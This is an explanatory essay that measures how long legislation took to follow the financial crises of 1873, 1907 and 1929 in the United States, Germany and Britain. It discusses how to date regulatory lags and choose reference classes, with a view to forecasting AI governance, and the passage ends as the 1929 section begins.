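# How long regulation took to follow major financial crises, and whether those lags help forecast AI governance

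## What counts as a regulatory lag

A regulatory lag is the time between a financial crisis and a given step in the official response to it. A financial crisis is a period in which important banks or markets fail, loans become expensive or impossible to get, and the prices of houses, shares and other assets drop. Governments usually step in quickly to stop the damage but take longer to change the rules. Some have changed them within months, others have needed decades, and after some crises the rules stayed the same.

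Financial history offers many regulatory lags, and the laws that end them have exact dates, which makes the record attractive for forecasting how soon governments would regulate artificial intelligence (AI) after a serious accident. But two careful people can look at the same crisis and the same laws and measure lags that differ by years, so we need to decide how to measure lags before comparing them.

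### How a panic works and how it stops

Most of these crises centred on a panic, which banks are prone to because they take deposits that customers may withdraw on any day and lend the money out for years. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and holds $10 million in cash and $95 million in long-term loans, all of which the borrowers are repaying on time. It is solvent, since it owns $5 million more than it owes. If a rumour then leads depositors to withdraw $40 million, the bank has to raise $30 million beyond its cash by selling loans quickly. At perhaps two-thirds of their value, it must sell $45 million of them, which leaves $50 million in loans against the $60 million it still owes. The bank has failed, though no borrower missed a payment and the rumour may have been false. Depositors who ran early got all their money, which gives depositors elsewhere a reason to run too.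 Other banks hoard cash instead of lending, businesses cannot finance their investments, and the forced sales lower prices for everyone who owns similar assets.

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained the logic of such runs in a 1983 model. They shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics with Ben Bernanke, whose work on the 1930s showed why the damage outlasts the panic. When a bank fails, its years of knowledge about which borrowers are likely to repay are lost, and other lenders cannot quickly rebuild that knowledge (Nobel Prize popular summary, *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises*, 2022).

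*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2022) describes two standard ways for governments to stop a run. They can insure deposits, so that nobody gains by withdrawing first, or they can act as a lender of last resort, an institution (usually a central bank) that lends to sound banks in a panic. If the bank above had borrowed its missing 30 million from such a lender, with its loans as security, it would have kept all 95 million of those loans and stayed solvent.

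Humphrey's 1989 history, *Lender of Last Resort*, traces the term to the banker Francis Baring in 1797 and the theory to Henry Thornton in 1802 and Walter Bagehot in 1873. In their classical version, the central bank lends only to sound banks, against good security and at a high rate, lets insolvent banks fail, and announces this policy in advance. Thornton also recognized that rescuing reckless banks encourages recklessness. Deposit insurance has the same defect. This is one reason panics tend to be followed by arguments about new rules, since a state that backs the banks will want a say in how much risk they take.

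### From the panic to binding rules

That argument can pass through five milestones, though not every crisis reaches all of them, and the order varies.

The first response to a crisis is usually an emergency measure to stop the panic. It is often temporary, such as a bailout or a bank holiday, in which the government shuts the banks so that nobody can withdraw money. The American bank holiday of March 1933 lasted seven business days. An official inquiry often follows, in which a commission or legislative committee tries to establish what went wrong and what to do about it. One year after the panic of 1907, Congress set up a commission under Senator Nelson Aldrich. Its study of other countries' financial systems inspired the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, according to Komai and Richardson (2011) in *A Brief History of Regulations Regarding Financial Markets in the United States*.

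The main statute, the most important milestone here, is the first law passed in direct response to the crisis that changed who supervises an industry or what its firms must do. Rescue laws count as emergency measures instead. For example, in January 1932 Congress chartered the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a public body that lent money to troubled financial institutions, but the law that created it is not a main statute. Rules that a stock exchange adopts on its own do not qualify either. Because only the first qualifying law counts, a larger one passed later does not change the date.

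The implementation lag is the time between the main statute and the compliance date, when firms have to obey the rules that carry it out. A statute seldom tells firms everything they must do. In the United States, regulations generally start with an act of Congress and supply the specific requirements (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Rulemaking Process*, 2011). A law might require banks to hold enough capital, for instance, and leave an agency to decide how much is enough. Writing these rules often takes years, and the implementation lag can be longer than all the earlier stages combined.

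### Where the clock starts and stops

The length of a regulatory lag depends on which events mark its start and end. Suppose that house prices in some country peak on 1 September 2000. On 1 March 2001 the country's biggest mortgage lender fails and a panic begins. Parliament passes a new banking law on 1 March 2003, and banks have to comply with the detailed rules from 1 September 2006. The lag is 24 months from the lender's failure to the law, 30 months from the peak in prices to the law, and 66 months from the failure to the day the rules took force. All three figures are correct, so a minister defending the government's record could quote 24 months and an opponent 66, and a reader who saw only one of these figures would not know about the other.

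Scholars disagree about when a crisis begins, and therefore about when to start measuring the lag. *Fractionalization, Crises, and Reform* (Mahmalat, 2020) reviewed 19 studies of whether economic crises lead to reform and found no agreed threshold for a crisis. Some researchers date an inflation crisis from when inflation reaches 20 per cent a year, others from 50 per cent. Mahmalat also sees a problem with any single threshold, because politicians act when they perceive conditions as intolerable, and that point differs between countries and decades. In the wider literature on crisis and policy, *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) coded 121 cases from 86 studies and found that only about 36 per cent included an explicit definition of a crisis.

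A regulatory lag is harder to define when the crisis lasts for years. Economists date the American savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among mortgage lenders, from 1984 to 1991. The last of the six important banking laws that followed came in 1993. The lag was therefore nine years if counted from the start of the crisis, or two if counted from its end.

The end of a lag is no easier to date than the start. Mahmalat separates the crisis, the legal reform, and the moment when the reform takes hold in practice, with a considerable gap between each and the next. One study in the review counted a health-care reform only when a new law coincided with a visible break in the spending data. By that standard, a law that nobody enforces would have no date. The test is reasonable for an economist interested in effects, but it would be close to unusable for older crises, where spending data are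 thin.

Measuring a lag also requires deciding which laws resulted from which crisis, and a common method is to set a time window. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, treats an American banking law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of the crisis's end. Two years is the life of one Congress, and the window leaves time for an election to bring in a new majority. The rule is clear and easy to repeat, but it measures lags poorly because it excludes long ones in advance. It would classify the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 as unrelated to the panic of 1907, although the chain from the panic through Aldrich's commission to the act is well documented. A wider window catches more slow reforms but, as Mahmalat notes, makes it less certain that the crisis, and not some later event, produced them.

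The choice of which laws to count also affects the findings. Romano reports a significant association between crises and major banking laws. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, ranked laws by a citation index instead of using an official list, and found that crises explain securities laws well but banking laws much less well.

From here on, a lag is the number of months from a trigger, meaning a dated event such as a bank's failure or a market crash, to the main statute, unless a sentence names another milestone. A law counts as a response to a crisis if there is evidence that legislators meant it as one, such as an inquiry whose findings shaped the bill, however long the law took to pass. This requires judgement in each case, but that seems better than a cut-off that would exclude slow responses.

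People often measure a regulatory lag from the arrival of a new technology or practice, but the question here concerns the first crisis it caused. In the early 2000s, for example, new kinds of firms outside the regulated banking sector began funding long-term assets with short-term money, as banks do. Runs on these "shadow banks" were central to the 2008 crisis. Lawmakers left them alone for most of a decade after they appeared, but the wait after the crisis was far shorter. The lag from arrival measures how long a society lives with something before regulating it, while the lag from a crisis measures how fast a government moves once the harm is plain. Complaints that the law trails AI by many years are normally about the lag from arrival, whereas the lags from financial history run from crises. Comparing the two makes AI governance look slow whatever governments do. If AI lags were also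 measured from crises, a law passed before any crisis would count as having no lag.

### Base rates and the crises that led to nothing

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in similar past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting point. If seven out of ten past panics led to a new law within five years, 70 per cent is a sensible first guess for the next panic, before we know anything specific about it. The ten panics are the reference class, meaning the past cases the forecaster chose to calculate the base rate from, and most of the difficulty is in choosing them.

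Congress passed important banking laws in response to all three modern American crises that Romano covers (1929–33, 1984–91 and 2007–10), which gives a forecaster a base rate of 100 per cent. Romano calls it an "iron law" that Congress never lets a financial crisis go unanswered. But three cases are few, and the economists who compiled the lists of crises mostly looked for severe stress in the banks together with government intervention, so a panic that the government ignored is less likely to be listed. Capano and colleagues, who review studies of many countries and kinds of crisis, conclude that policy change after a crisis is neither uniform nor inevitable, and that governments may do nothing or make a symbolic gesture. Even their sample leans towards cases where governments acted. Some 85 per cent of the studies report a policy change, but the search paired "crisis" with "policymaking"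 or "policy change", and scholars have less to write about when nothing happens.

A crisis with no main statute by the time counting stops is a censored case, meaning that only its minimum lag is known. If a panic struck ten years ago and there is still no law, its lag is at least 120 months, and one might never pass.

Leaving out crises that have not led to a law makes the typical lag look shorter and a law look certain. Suppose three of five crises led to laws, after 12, 24 and 36 months, and the other two had led to none after 120 months. The average lag for the three with laws is 24 months. The median lag for all five is 36 months, and only three in five led to a law within ten years. Recording the two unfinished lags as 120 months would still make the average too low, since the true lags are longer. Statistical methods can handle unfinished lags, but only if the data include them.

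A list of crises that led to famous laws is a very poor reference class for estimating regulatory lag. It leaves out crises that produced no law, and it tends to leave out late laws, because the longer a law takes, the less likely people are to remember which crisis prompted it. Both omissions make the typical lag look shorter than it is.

The length of a lag does not show whether a law is good or bad. Romano worries that legislators who want to be seen to act write crisis laws before anyone understands what has happened, and that these laws are then hard to revise because the American system gives opponents of change so many places to block it. By Romano's count, crisis-driven banking laws contain an average of 1,220 binding words such as "shall" and "must", against 339 in other banking laws. Crisis laws therefore impose more requirements, but not necessarily the wrong ones, and Romano allows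 that a system of very large and entangled banks may need complicated rules. Ohlrogge notes that other scholars see crises as the push that constructive reform needs. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes the popular theory that Congress legislates on finance only when opportunistic activists exploit a crisis that neither they nor the legislators fully understand.

A law that passes quickly may have been written long before. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Relief Act on 9 March 1933, during the bank holiday and days after Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration. Officials under his predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had written it, and Komai and Richardson report that it had been on Hoover's desk for many months.

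## The panic of 1873: quick currency laws, no banking reform

Congress responded quickly to the panic of 1873, passing two financial laws within sixteen months, but neither law made bank runs less likely.

### From Vienna to New York

The Vienna stock exchange crashed on 9 May 1873, after a boom in which Austrian and German investors had bought shares in hundreds of newly founded companies. It crashed again in September. Richardson and Sablik write in *Banking Panics of the Gilded Age* that the two crashes led European investors to sell their American securities, especially railroad bonds.

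American railroads depended on those buyers. In his *Fifth Annual Message* that December, President Ulysses S. Grant reported more than 25,000 miles of new track in four years. The companies had built more track than demand supported, and they had to keep selling bonds to pay off old debts. When the buyers left, many railroads defaulted. Jay Cooke and Company, a prominent bank that had come to depend on the unfinished Northern Pacific Railway, failed on 18 September.

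The New York Stock Exchange closed two days later, for the first time in its history, and stayed shut for ten days. On 24 September the New York Clearing House, the association through which the city's banks settled payments, suspended cash payments. The panic eased in mid-October. By then at least a hundred banks had failed (101, according to a table in a Macmillan textbook).

How far Vienna caused the crisis depends on perspective. Davies (2020), in *'Mingled in an almost inextricable confusion'*, compares what financiers and commentators wrote in Austria, Germany and the United States, and finds that the Americans had a weaker sense of being caught in one international crisis. Cooke's failure is therefore the natural trigger for measuring how long American laws took. Counting from the first Vienna crash would add four months to every American lag.

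The panic spread quickly through the banks because of where they kept their reserves. Most of the important banks were national banks, chartered under federal laws of 1863 and 1864. Under those laws, a country bank with $100,000 in deposits needed a $15,000 reserve, but it could keep $9,000 of that in a New York bank, which paid interest on it. The New York bank had to hold a quarter of the $9,000 in cash and could lend out the rest. The country bank's $15,000 reserve was therefore backed by $8,250 in cash, some of it hundreds of miles away.

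Much of the money New York banks lent went to stockbrokers as call loans, which a bank could demand back on any day. One broker can repay such a loan by selling shares, but if every bank calls its loans at once, the brokers are all selling into a falling market. After 20 September they had no open exchange to sell on. In his December message, Grant described the same chain of events and added that country banks recalled their money from New York every autumn, when farmers needed cash to move the harvest.

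The country also lacked a lender of last resort. Britain had the Bank of England, but the federal charter of the last American central bank had expired in 1836. One possible substitute was the $44 million the Treasury held back in greenbacks, paper money issued during the Civil War that the government did not yet exchange for gold. Financial History (2025) recounts that a senator wrote to Grant the day after Cooke's failure to ask for their release, and that Grant refused. The other substitute was the Clearing House, whose members pooled their reserves and settled debts among themselves with loan certificates, which were IOUs backed by a bank's securities. This freed cash for depositors, but the arrangement was for New York banks, and a bank in Ohio had no right to borrow there.

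### Three bills about paper money

In December, Grant urged Congress to pass laws to prevent another panic. He proposed forbidding national banks to pay interest on deposits, because that interest drew country money to New York, and requiring them to hold their reserves in their own vaults. He also wanted a currency that could expand in the autumn and shrink again afterwards.

Congress first tried to expand the money supply. In the spring of 1874 it passed what became known as the Inflation Bill, which nominally allowed another $100 million of greenbacks and banknotes. Grant vetoed it on 22 April, seven months after Cooke's failure, and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override him. Grant wrote in his *Veto Message on Monetary Legislation* that more paper money would break repeated promises by Congress, both parties and himself to return to gold.

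The bill would also have reformed banking by requiring banks to hold three-quarters of their reserves themselves and forbidding interest on the rest, which was close to what Grant had requested in December. In his veto message, Grant mentioned these clauses only as a reason the bill might end up shrinking the currency. If he had signed it, the United States would have had a law addressing the weak point of its banking system within seven months of the panic. The law would have been only a partial fix, because a bank that ran out of cash would still have had nowhere to borrow, but no later bill of the 1870s came as close to fixing the problem.

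The compromise that followed became law on 20 June 1874, nine months after the trigger. U.S. Congress' *An act fixing the amount of United States notes* capped greenbacks at $382 million, $26 million above the level of early 1873, because the Treasury had by then spent part of the reserve that Grant had refused to release in September. The act also moved up to $55 million of banknote rights from states that had more than their share to states that had less. The main changes for banks concerned reserves. Banks now had to hold reserves only against deposits, not against the notes they issued. In return, each had to keep a fund equal to 5 per cent of its notes at the Treasury in Washington, which would redeem the notes from that fund.

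The reserve clause made depositors slightly worse off. Before the act, a country bank with $200,000 in deposits and $90,000 in notes needed a reserve of 15 per cent of both, or $43,500. Afterwards it needed $30,000, and since the redemption fund counted towards the total, $4,500 of that could sit in Washington, where the bank couldn't use it to pay depositors at the counter. The old note reserve had not been a problem in 1873. People ran from deposits rather than banknotes, which were backed by government bonds. Grant observed that people were hoarding paper money as they had once hoarded gold.

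Grant signed the third measure, the Resumption Act, on 14 January 1875, according to his *Message Approving Specie Resumption Act*. It committed the Treasury to exchange greenbacks for coin from 1 January 1879. According to the text in HistoryCentral's *Resumption Of Specie Act*, it also lifted the national limit on banknotes and ordered the Treasury to retire $80 in greenbacks for every $100 in new banknotes, until $300 million in greenbacks remained. It repealed the seven-month-old scheme for moving banknotes between states.

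The panic only partly explains the date of this law. The House had voted 144 to 6 in 1865 for an early return to gold, and an act of 1869 had pledged one. Congress hurried in the winter of 1874–75 because the Republicans had lost the House in November. The Spectator, in London, commented that they had to act before the new Congress met or leave the credit to their rivals. The depression after the panic probably contributed to that defeat, so the crisis had some influence, but through the voters and on a question that was already ten years old.

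All three bills were therefore about how much paper money there should be and what should back it. The parties had been arguing about this since the war, and the panic gave each side a new reason to keep its position. Bank reserves had no comparable following. *Political Bubbles* (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, 2012) attributes Washington's poor record after financial crises to ideology, institutions and interests, stressing rigid beliefs about the role of government and the many points at which a bill can be blocked. The book is mostly about the twentieth century and 2008, but both factors were present in 1874, when the president's convictions about gold and his veto power together defeated the reserve clauses. Its account fits less well on speed, since Congress acted quickly, but on the currency rather than on banking.

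McCarty and colleagues also note that Washington tended to respond to the old panics with relief for debtors. It did so in 1874. Grant had asked Congress to stop creditors from forcing businesses into bankruptcy merely for suspending payment. Two days after the currency act, Congress made forced bankruptcy harder by requiring the support of at least a quarter of the creditors, holding a third of the debt. It repealed the bankruptcy law in 1878.

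American banking after 1873 is better classified as a censored case, with a lag of at least 409 months from Cooke's failure to October 1907, than as a case with a nine-month lag. Richardson and Sablik find no substantial reform before the panic of 1907, despite further panics in 1884, 1890 and 1893, and the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 responded to the 1907 panic. The act of June 1874 literally qualifies as a main statute with a lag of nine months, because it changed what banks had to do. Counting it would be misleading, however, because it loosened a rule that had played no part in the panic.

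### The Interstate Commerce Act

Railroads had brought on the panic, so the main statute to follow it was perhaps a railroad law, the Interstate Commerce Act of 4 February 1887. The act was the first to put a whole American industry under a federal regulatory commission. It required railroads to charge reasonable rates and publish them, banned secret rebates to favoured customers, and generally forbade charging more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line. If it was a response to the panic, the lag was 13 years and four months.

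Some evidence links the panic to railroad regulation. Grant told Congress that the question of "cheap transportation" had contributed to the panic and might even have caused it. In March 1874 the House passed a bill to create federal railroad commissioners, but the bill died in the Senate. The long depression that followed the panic also made farmers angrier about freight rates and pushed the railroads into price wars, and then into cartels to end them.

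But the movement for regulation began before the panic. Illinois had set up a railroad commission in 1871, and Grant mentions that Congress had appointed its committee on transportation in the session before Cooke failed. Several later events did more to produce the act. Congress considered rate bills for over a decade without enacting one, and a Senate committee held hearings across the country in 1885. On 25 October 1886, the Supreme Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that states could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed their borders. Only Congress could now regulate those rates, and the act became law a little over three months later. Gabriel Kolko's history *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) argues that many railroad managers wanted federal rules because their cartels kept collapsing.

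The act's content also suggests that it was not a response to the panic. Investors in 1873 had lost money on overbuilt railroads that depended on selling bonds, but the act addressed shippers' complaints and did nothing to limit railroad borrowing. Without evidence that legislators meant it as a response to the panic, it does not qualify as one. Including it would add a 160-month lag to the record and make Congress look slow to respond to the panic, when the act had a different purpose.

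### Germany's eleven years and Britain's ten months

Germany took nearly as long, but the link to the crash is much clearer there. A law of June 1870 had allowed anyone to found a joint-stock company without state permission, and promoters founded more than 900 in the next few years. Many sold shares at inflated prices in businesses that barely existed. The boom collapsed after the Vienna crash, and the promoter Heinrich Quistorp's large Berlin group of companies failed that autumn.

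The Reichstag, the German parliament, changed company law on 18 July 1884, just over 11 years (134 months) after the crash in Vienna. The new law set a minimum of 1,000 marks for most shares, to keep small savers out of speculative ventures. It also made founders liable for false statements, required an independent check on some new companies, and barred supervisory board members from also serving as managers. These provisions match the frauds of the boom closely enough for the law to count as a main statute.

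In the meantime Germany, like the United States, had passed monetary legislation quickly. A bank law of 14 March 1875, 22 months after the crash, created the Reichsbank, a central bank. The law is weak evidence of a response to the crash, because the empire dated only from 1871 and was still merging its member states' currencies, which required a common bank with or without a crash. Davies argues that the panics shaped the decade's monetary debates in all three countries, a weaker claim than that they caused the laws.

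Company law had no such timetable. The liberals who had abolished state approval in 1870 were still influential, and many blamed individual swindlers and gullible buyers more than the law. The government also wanted to reform the law for every kind of company, and it consulted at length. The empire's highest commercial court gave an opinion on the abuses in 1877, and a commission of experts worked through a draft in the early 1880s. The urgency had gone by the time the bill passed, though the delay may have improved the drafting.

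Britain suffered less in 1873, and its comparable shock came when the City of Glasgow Bank closed on 2 October 1878. Its directors had hidden enormous bad loans behind false accounts. Like most British banks of the time, it had unlimited liability, so shareholders owed whatever the bank could not pay. The liquidators demanded £2,750 for every £100 of stock. Depositors got their money back, but most of the roughly 1,800 shareholders were ruined. A court in Edinburgh convicted the directors within four months of the closure.

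The Companies Act 1879 received royal assent on 15 August, ten months after the bank closed. It let unlimited banks convert to limited liability while keeping reserve capital that could be called up from shareholders only if the bank failed. It also made annual audits compulsory for banks that adopted limited liability from then on, which is enough to count it as a main statute.

Several things explain why Britain took ten months to legislate and Germany eleven years. The Glasgow failure was one event with a known cause and convicted culprits, whereas the German boom had involved hundreds of companies and a dispute over who was to blame. The British remedy was also narrow and largely in place. Banks had been able to register with limited liability since 1858, and the new act mainly made it easier for existing ones to switch. Above all, the banks had reason to welcome the act, because their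 wealthier shareholders were frightened and might sell to people who could not pay in a crisis. Most of the unlimited banks converted in the early 1880s. The German law burdened company promoters in every industry and gave them little in return.

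## The panic of 1907: a stopgap in seven months, a central bank in six years

Congress had failed to repair the banking system after 1873, and it broke down again in October 1907. Congress passed a temporary law within seven months of the breakdown but took 74 months to create the Federal Reserve.

### The run on the Knickerbocker Trust

On 16 October 1907 two speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, lost heavily trying to corner the shares of a copper company, that is, to buy so many that anyone who needed the shares would have to pay their price. Depositors then ran on banks with ties to the two men. The New York Clearing House stopped these runs within days by examining the banks, declaring them solvent, forcing out their managers and lending the banks money.

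The run then moved to the trust companies. These firms began by managing estates, but by 1907 they also took deposits that customers could withdraw on demand. Those in New York City held $1.2 billion in assets, compared with $1.36 billion in the city's national banks. On 18 October news broke that Charles Barney, president of the Knickerbocker Trust Company, was an associate of Morse. Moen and Tallman describe what followed in *The Panic of 1907*. On 21 October another bank asked the Clearing House to lend to the Knickerbocker, and the Clearing House refused because the Knickerbocker was not a member. J. P. Morgan, the most powerful banker in the country, then sent a younger banker, Benjamin Strong, to look at the Knickerbocker's books. Strong could not tell in the time available whether the company was solvent, so Morgan also refused to lend. On 22 October, after paying out nearly $8 million,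 the Knickerbocker closed. The lags below are measured from that closure.

Trust companies were vulnerable to runs because they held little cash and had no lender to turn to. They kept about 5 per cent of their deposits in cash, against 25 per cent at national banks. According to Moen and Tallman (1999), in *Why Didn't the United States Establish a Central Bank*, the trusts cleared their payments through the Clearing House until 1903, when they left rather than meet its demand to raise their cash to 10 per cent. Trusts could also buy real estate and shares, which national banks could not. Tallman and Moen, in *Lessons from the Panic of 1907*, conclude that this unequal regulation concentrated the riskier assets in the trusts.

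The trusts' trouble spread to the stock market because brokers relied on them for loans to start each day's trading. A broker borrowed from a trust in the morning without security, a kind of loan national banks could not legally make. The broker then bought shares, pledged them to a national bank for an overnight call loan, and used that money to repay the trust by the end of the day. When depositors ran on the trusts, the morning loans dried up. The annual interest rate on call loans rose from 9.5 to 70 per cent on the day the Knickerbocker closed, and to 100 per cent two days later.

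The United States had no central bank, but Morgan changed his mind and organized a rescue. According to Romero (2015), in *Jekyll Island*, the bankers Morgan assembled made loans of $10 million for the Trust Company of America, the next trust to suffer a run, and $35 million for the stock exchange. Figures in The Chicago Banker (1908) imply that the Treasury also helped by adding about $71 million to its deposits in national banks between August and mid-November. The Clearing House did not issue its loan certificates until 26 October, the same day its members began limiting cash withdrawals.

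This was a poor substitute for a lender of last resort, because help depended on whether a firm belonged to the right group and on what one or two men could learn about its books in a day. Frydman and Hilt find in *The Panic of 1907* that some depositors withdrew their money because they wrongly thought their trust company was involved in the scandal. New York's trusts lost more than a third of their deposits between August and December, and American industrial output fell 17 per cent in 1908. The Knickerbocker reopened in March 1908 with new capital.

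### The states moved first

Oklahoma passed a law guaranteeing bank deposits on 17 December 1907, eight weeks after the trigger. It had become a state only that November, and its first legislature was writing its laws from scratch. Kansas, Nebraska, South Dakota and Texas passed deposit guarantee laws within two years, according to *Postal savings*. The panic probably helped these laws pass, but members of Congress had been proposing deposit insurance since 1886. Seven of the eight states that adopted it by 1917 were farm states west of the Mississippi, far from the trusts that had failed, according to FDIC's *Antecedents of Federal Deposit Insurance*.

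New York's response is much easier to connect to the panic. In November 1907 Governor Charles Evans Hughes appointed a committee of six heads of banks and trust companies, and by October 1908 the legislature had enacted most of its main proposals. A National Monetary Commission study of state banking laws (1911) describes the changes. Since 1906 a New York City trust company had needed a reserve of 15 per cent of its deposits, but only a third of that had to be cash. The 1908 law required the whole 15 per cent in cash but exempted deposits that customers could not withdraw within 30 days. For a trust with $10 million in demand deposits, the minimum cash reserve rose from $500,000 to $1.5 million.

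The legislature also acted against chains of banks. Promoters built these chains by buying shares in one bank, pledging them as security for a loan, using the loan to buy into a second bank, and repeating the process. The new law barred banks and trust companies from lending against more than 10 per cent of another bank's stock.

New York could act quickly because it already had a banking superintendent and a reserve rule to amend, and because the committee included people from the industry it was regulating. The industry's influence also limited the reform. Moen and Tallman report that the city's national banks could not get the state to make trusts keep higher reserves at the Clearing House.

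The New York law would count as a main statute, with a lag of under a year, if it had covered more than one state. Counting only national laws keeps this case comparable with the others, but it makes the response look slower than it was for the firms at the centre of the panic.

### The stopgap of May 1908

Congress agreed that the supply of paper money should be able to grow in a panic, but disagreed about how. National banks still had to back their notes with government bonds, which were in limited supply. Some legislators wanted banks to issue notes against their ordinary assets, and others wanted a central bank. According to the Richmond Fed, Congress could not settle this and passed a temporary measure. The Aldrich-Vreeland Act passed the House by 166 votes to 140, with no Democrat in favour, and Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 30 May 1908.

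The act let ten or more national banks with at least $5 million in combined capital form a currency association. In an emergency, a member bank could hand the association securities or short-term business debts and receive new banknotes to pay out to depositors. A tax on the notes gave banks a reason to retire them when the panic was over. The act capped the emergency currency at $500 million and was due to expire on 30 June 1914. It also created Senator Aldrich's eighteen-member National Monetary Commission to work out a permanent reform.

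The act does not count as the main statute, because it only gave banks the option of issuing emergency notes, and none did so for six years. William Ridgely, the official in charge of national banks, had warned in 1907 that issuing such notes would be "a confession of weakness" that no bank would risk until it was desperate. McCarty and colleagues also date the substantial response to 1913. Still, a forecaster who predicted in October 1907 that Congress would pass a banking law within a year would have been right.

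### Five and a half years of argument

The Federal Reserve Act became law on 23 December 1913. The National Monetary Commission's work took up 43 of the 74 months between the panic and the Act. Its members and advisers toured European capitals, and it published 48 reports. Senator Nelson Aldrich, its chairman, was sceptical of a central bank before the tour and came back convinced that the country needed one.

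In November 1910 Aldrich took five men to a private club on Jekyll Island, off the coast of Georgia, to write the plan. Three of them, Paul Warburg, Frank Vanderlip and Henry Davison, were New York financiers. The group travelled under first names and pretended to be going duck hunting. *The Meeting at Jekyll Island*, by Richardson and Romero, explains that they did this because Aldrich feared their Wall Street ties would sink the bill. The participants denied for twenty years that the meeting had happened.

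Drafting such a plan was new for New York bankers. Moen and Tallman argue that this change is why a central bank followed the panic of 1907 and not those of 1873 or 1893. Earlier panics had hit the Clearing House's members, whom it could examine and rescue. In 1907 the trouble began in large firms that it knew little about. Warburg recalled that James Stillman, head of the National City Bank, had read his paper on central banking in 1903 and asked him why he could not leave things alone. Stillman came back to ask for the paper in the middle of the 1907 panic, and Warburg told him that reform would now take years of educational work.

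Warburg published that story in 1930, when he had an interest in looking far-sighted, but the change of mind among New York bankers fits what they did next. That shift explains why a serious proposal existed but not why a law passed, because Congress never voted on the bankers' own version.

The Commission sent its final report and a bill to Congress in January 1912. The bill proposed a National Reserve Association with fifteen branches and a board of 46, of whom the government would appoint six. The association would also supply the list of three names from which its head was chosen. Critics in both chambers objected that the bill would give the largest banks control of the banking system. By then Aldrich had retired from the Senate, and his party, the Republicans, had lost the House in the 1910 elections. The plan would have had a much better chance if the Commission had reported two years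 earlier, when the Republicans still controlled Congress.

The politics then got worse for the bankers. From May 1912 to February 1913, a House subcommittee under Arsène Pujo held hearings on the "money trust", the alleged control of the country's credit by a few New York financiers. Morgan testified. In the summer of 1912, the Democratic platform opposed the Aldrich plan but called for banking reform. In November, Woodrow Wilson won the presidency and the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which ended the Aldrich bill and made a different bill possible.

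The Democrats also disagreed about control. Carter Glass, who led the House work on the bill, wanted up to twenty independent regional banks run by bankers, with no central board. Wilson insisted on a board of presidential appointees because he believed that neither Congress nor the public would accept less, and gave the bankers an advisory council instead. The bill then moved quickly, according to LLSDC's *The Federal Reserve Act of 1913*, a law librarian's chronology. Glass and Senator Robert Owen introduced their bills on 26 June 1913. The House passed its version in September by 287 votes to 85, the Senate banking committee deadlocked 6 to 6 in November, and both chambers approved the final text just before Christmas, less than six months after the bills were introduced.

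### What survived of the Aldrich plan

The Federal Reserve Act kept most of the Aldrich plan's mechanisms. Under both designs, regional institutions held the reserves of member banks, issued currency, lent against short-term business debts and cleared cheques. Gary Richardson, then the Federal Reserve System's historian, told Romero that "a lot of it is word for word". The act changed who was in charge by replacing one association and its branches with eight to twelve separate regional banks, and the 46-member board with one that the president appointed.

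Glass and Warburg later argued in print over who deserved credit for the Federal Reserve Act. Glass claimed the key ideas as his own in a 1927 memoir, and Warburg replied with two volumes that compared the bills line by line. Warburg had the better case on the mechanics, but the Aldrich plan had not failed because of its mechanics.

Neither design required trust companies to join. Early drafts of the Aldrich plan would have brought every state bank and trust company into the system, but the drafters dropped the idea. The Federal Reserve Act required only national banks to join. Komai and Richardson note that the states continued to supervise about two-thirds of commercial banks and all the trust companies. A trust company could therefore stay outside the new system, as the Knickerbocker had stayed outside the Clearing House.

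### The stopgap's one test

When war broke out in Europe in the summer of 1914, the Federal Reserve had been created by law but had not yet opened. Foreigners owned more than $4 billion in American railroad securities, including about $3 billion owned by the British, and could sell them in New York and take the proceeds home in gold. Silber calculates in *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914* (2007) that if the British had sold 5 per cent of their holdings, New York's banks would have lost half their reserves. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo had the stock exchange closed on 31 July, and it stayed shut for more than four months.

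He turned to the Aldrich-Vreeland Act to stop depositors from draining the banks as well. The act would have expired five weeks earlier if the Federal Reserve Act had not extended it by a year. On 4 August Congress let the Treasury open the scheme to more national banks, and this time banks used it. Unlike Clearing House certificates, the emergency notes looked like ordinary banknotes and were good in any city. No general suspension of cash payments followed. The money supply grew at an annual rate of 9.8 per cent between August and October, whereas it had shrunk at a rate of 11.6 per cent in the last three months of 1907.

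Silber calls that contrast suggestive rather than conclusive, since the closed exchange also helped. *Liquidity Provision during the Crisis of 1914* also gives part of the credit to the Clearing House's loan certificates. Silber finds more direct evidence in June 1913, when McAdoo announced one evening that he would issue emergency currency to any qualifying bank that asked. No bank asked, but railroad shares rose more than 2.5 per cent the next day, their largest gain in the first half of that year. One day's prices are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a lender of last resort can calm people without lending.

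The regional Reserve Banks opened in mid-November 1914, almost 11 months after the act and 85 months after the Knickerbocker closed. Gold had stopped flowing out of the country a few days before.

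## The crash of 1929 and the laws of 1933 to 1940

After creating the Federal Reserve System in 1913, Congress did not pass another major law on bank safety until 1933, by which time thousands of banks had failed, most of them outside the System. The new laws came about 43 months after the stock market crash of October 1929 but only three months after the national bank holiday of March 1933. The first big wave of bank failures began a year after the crash, in a different part of the financial system, though people now tend to remember the crash and the failures as one disaster.

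### A crash, then a series of panics

The Dow Jones index of leading American shares rose from 63 in August 1921 to 381 in September 1929. Many buyers paid only about 10 per cent of the price and borrowed the rest, with the shares as security. Someone who put down $100 for $1,000 of shares lost the full $100 if the price fell by a tenth, and when lenders sold the shares to recover their loans, they pushed prices down further. The Dow fell nearly 13 per cent on 28 October 1929 and nearly 12 per cent the next day.

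The banks survived the crash. Richardson, Komai and colleagues explain in *Stock Market Crash of 1929* that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought government bonds, cut its interest rate and lent freely, so the city's banks could meet their customers' demands, which many trust companies could not do in 1907. The economic effects of the crash faded within a few months, and by the autumn of 1930 recovery seemed close.

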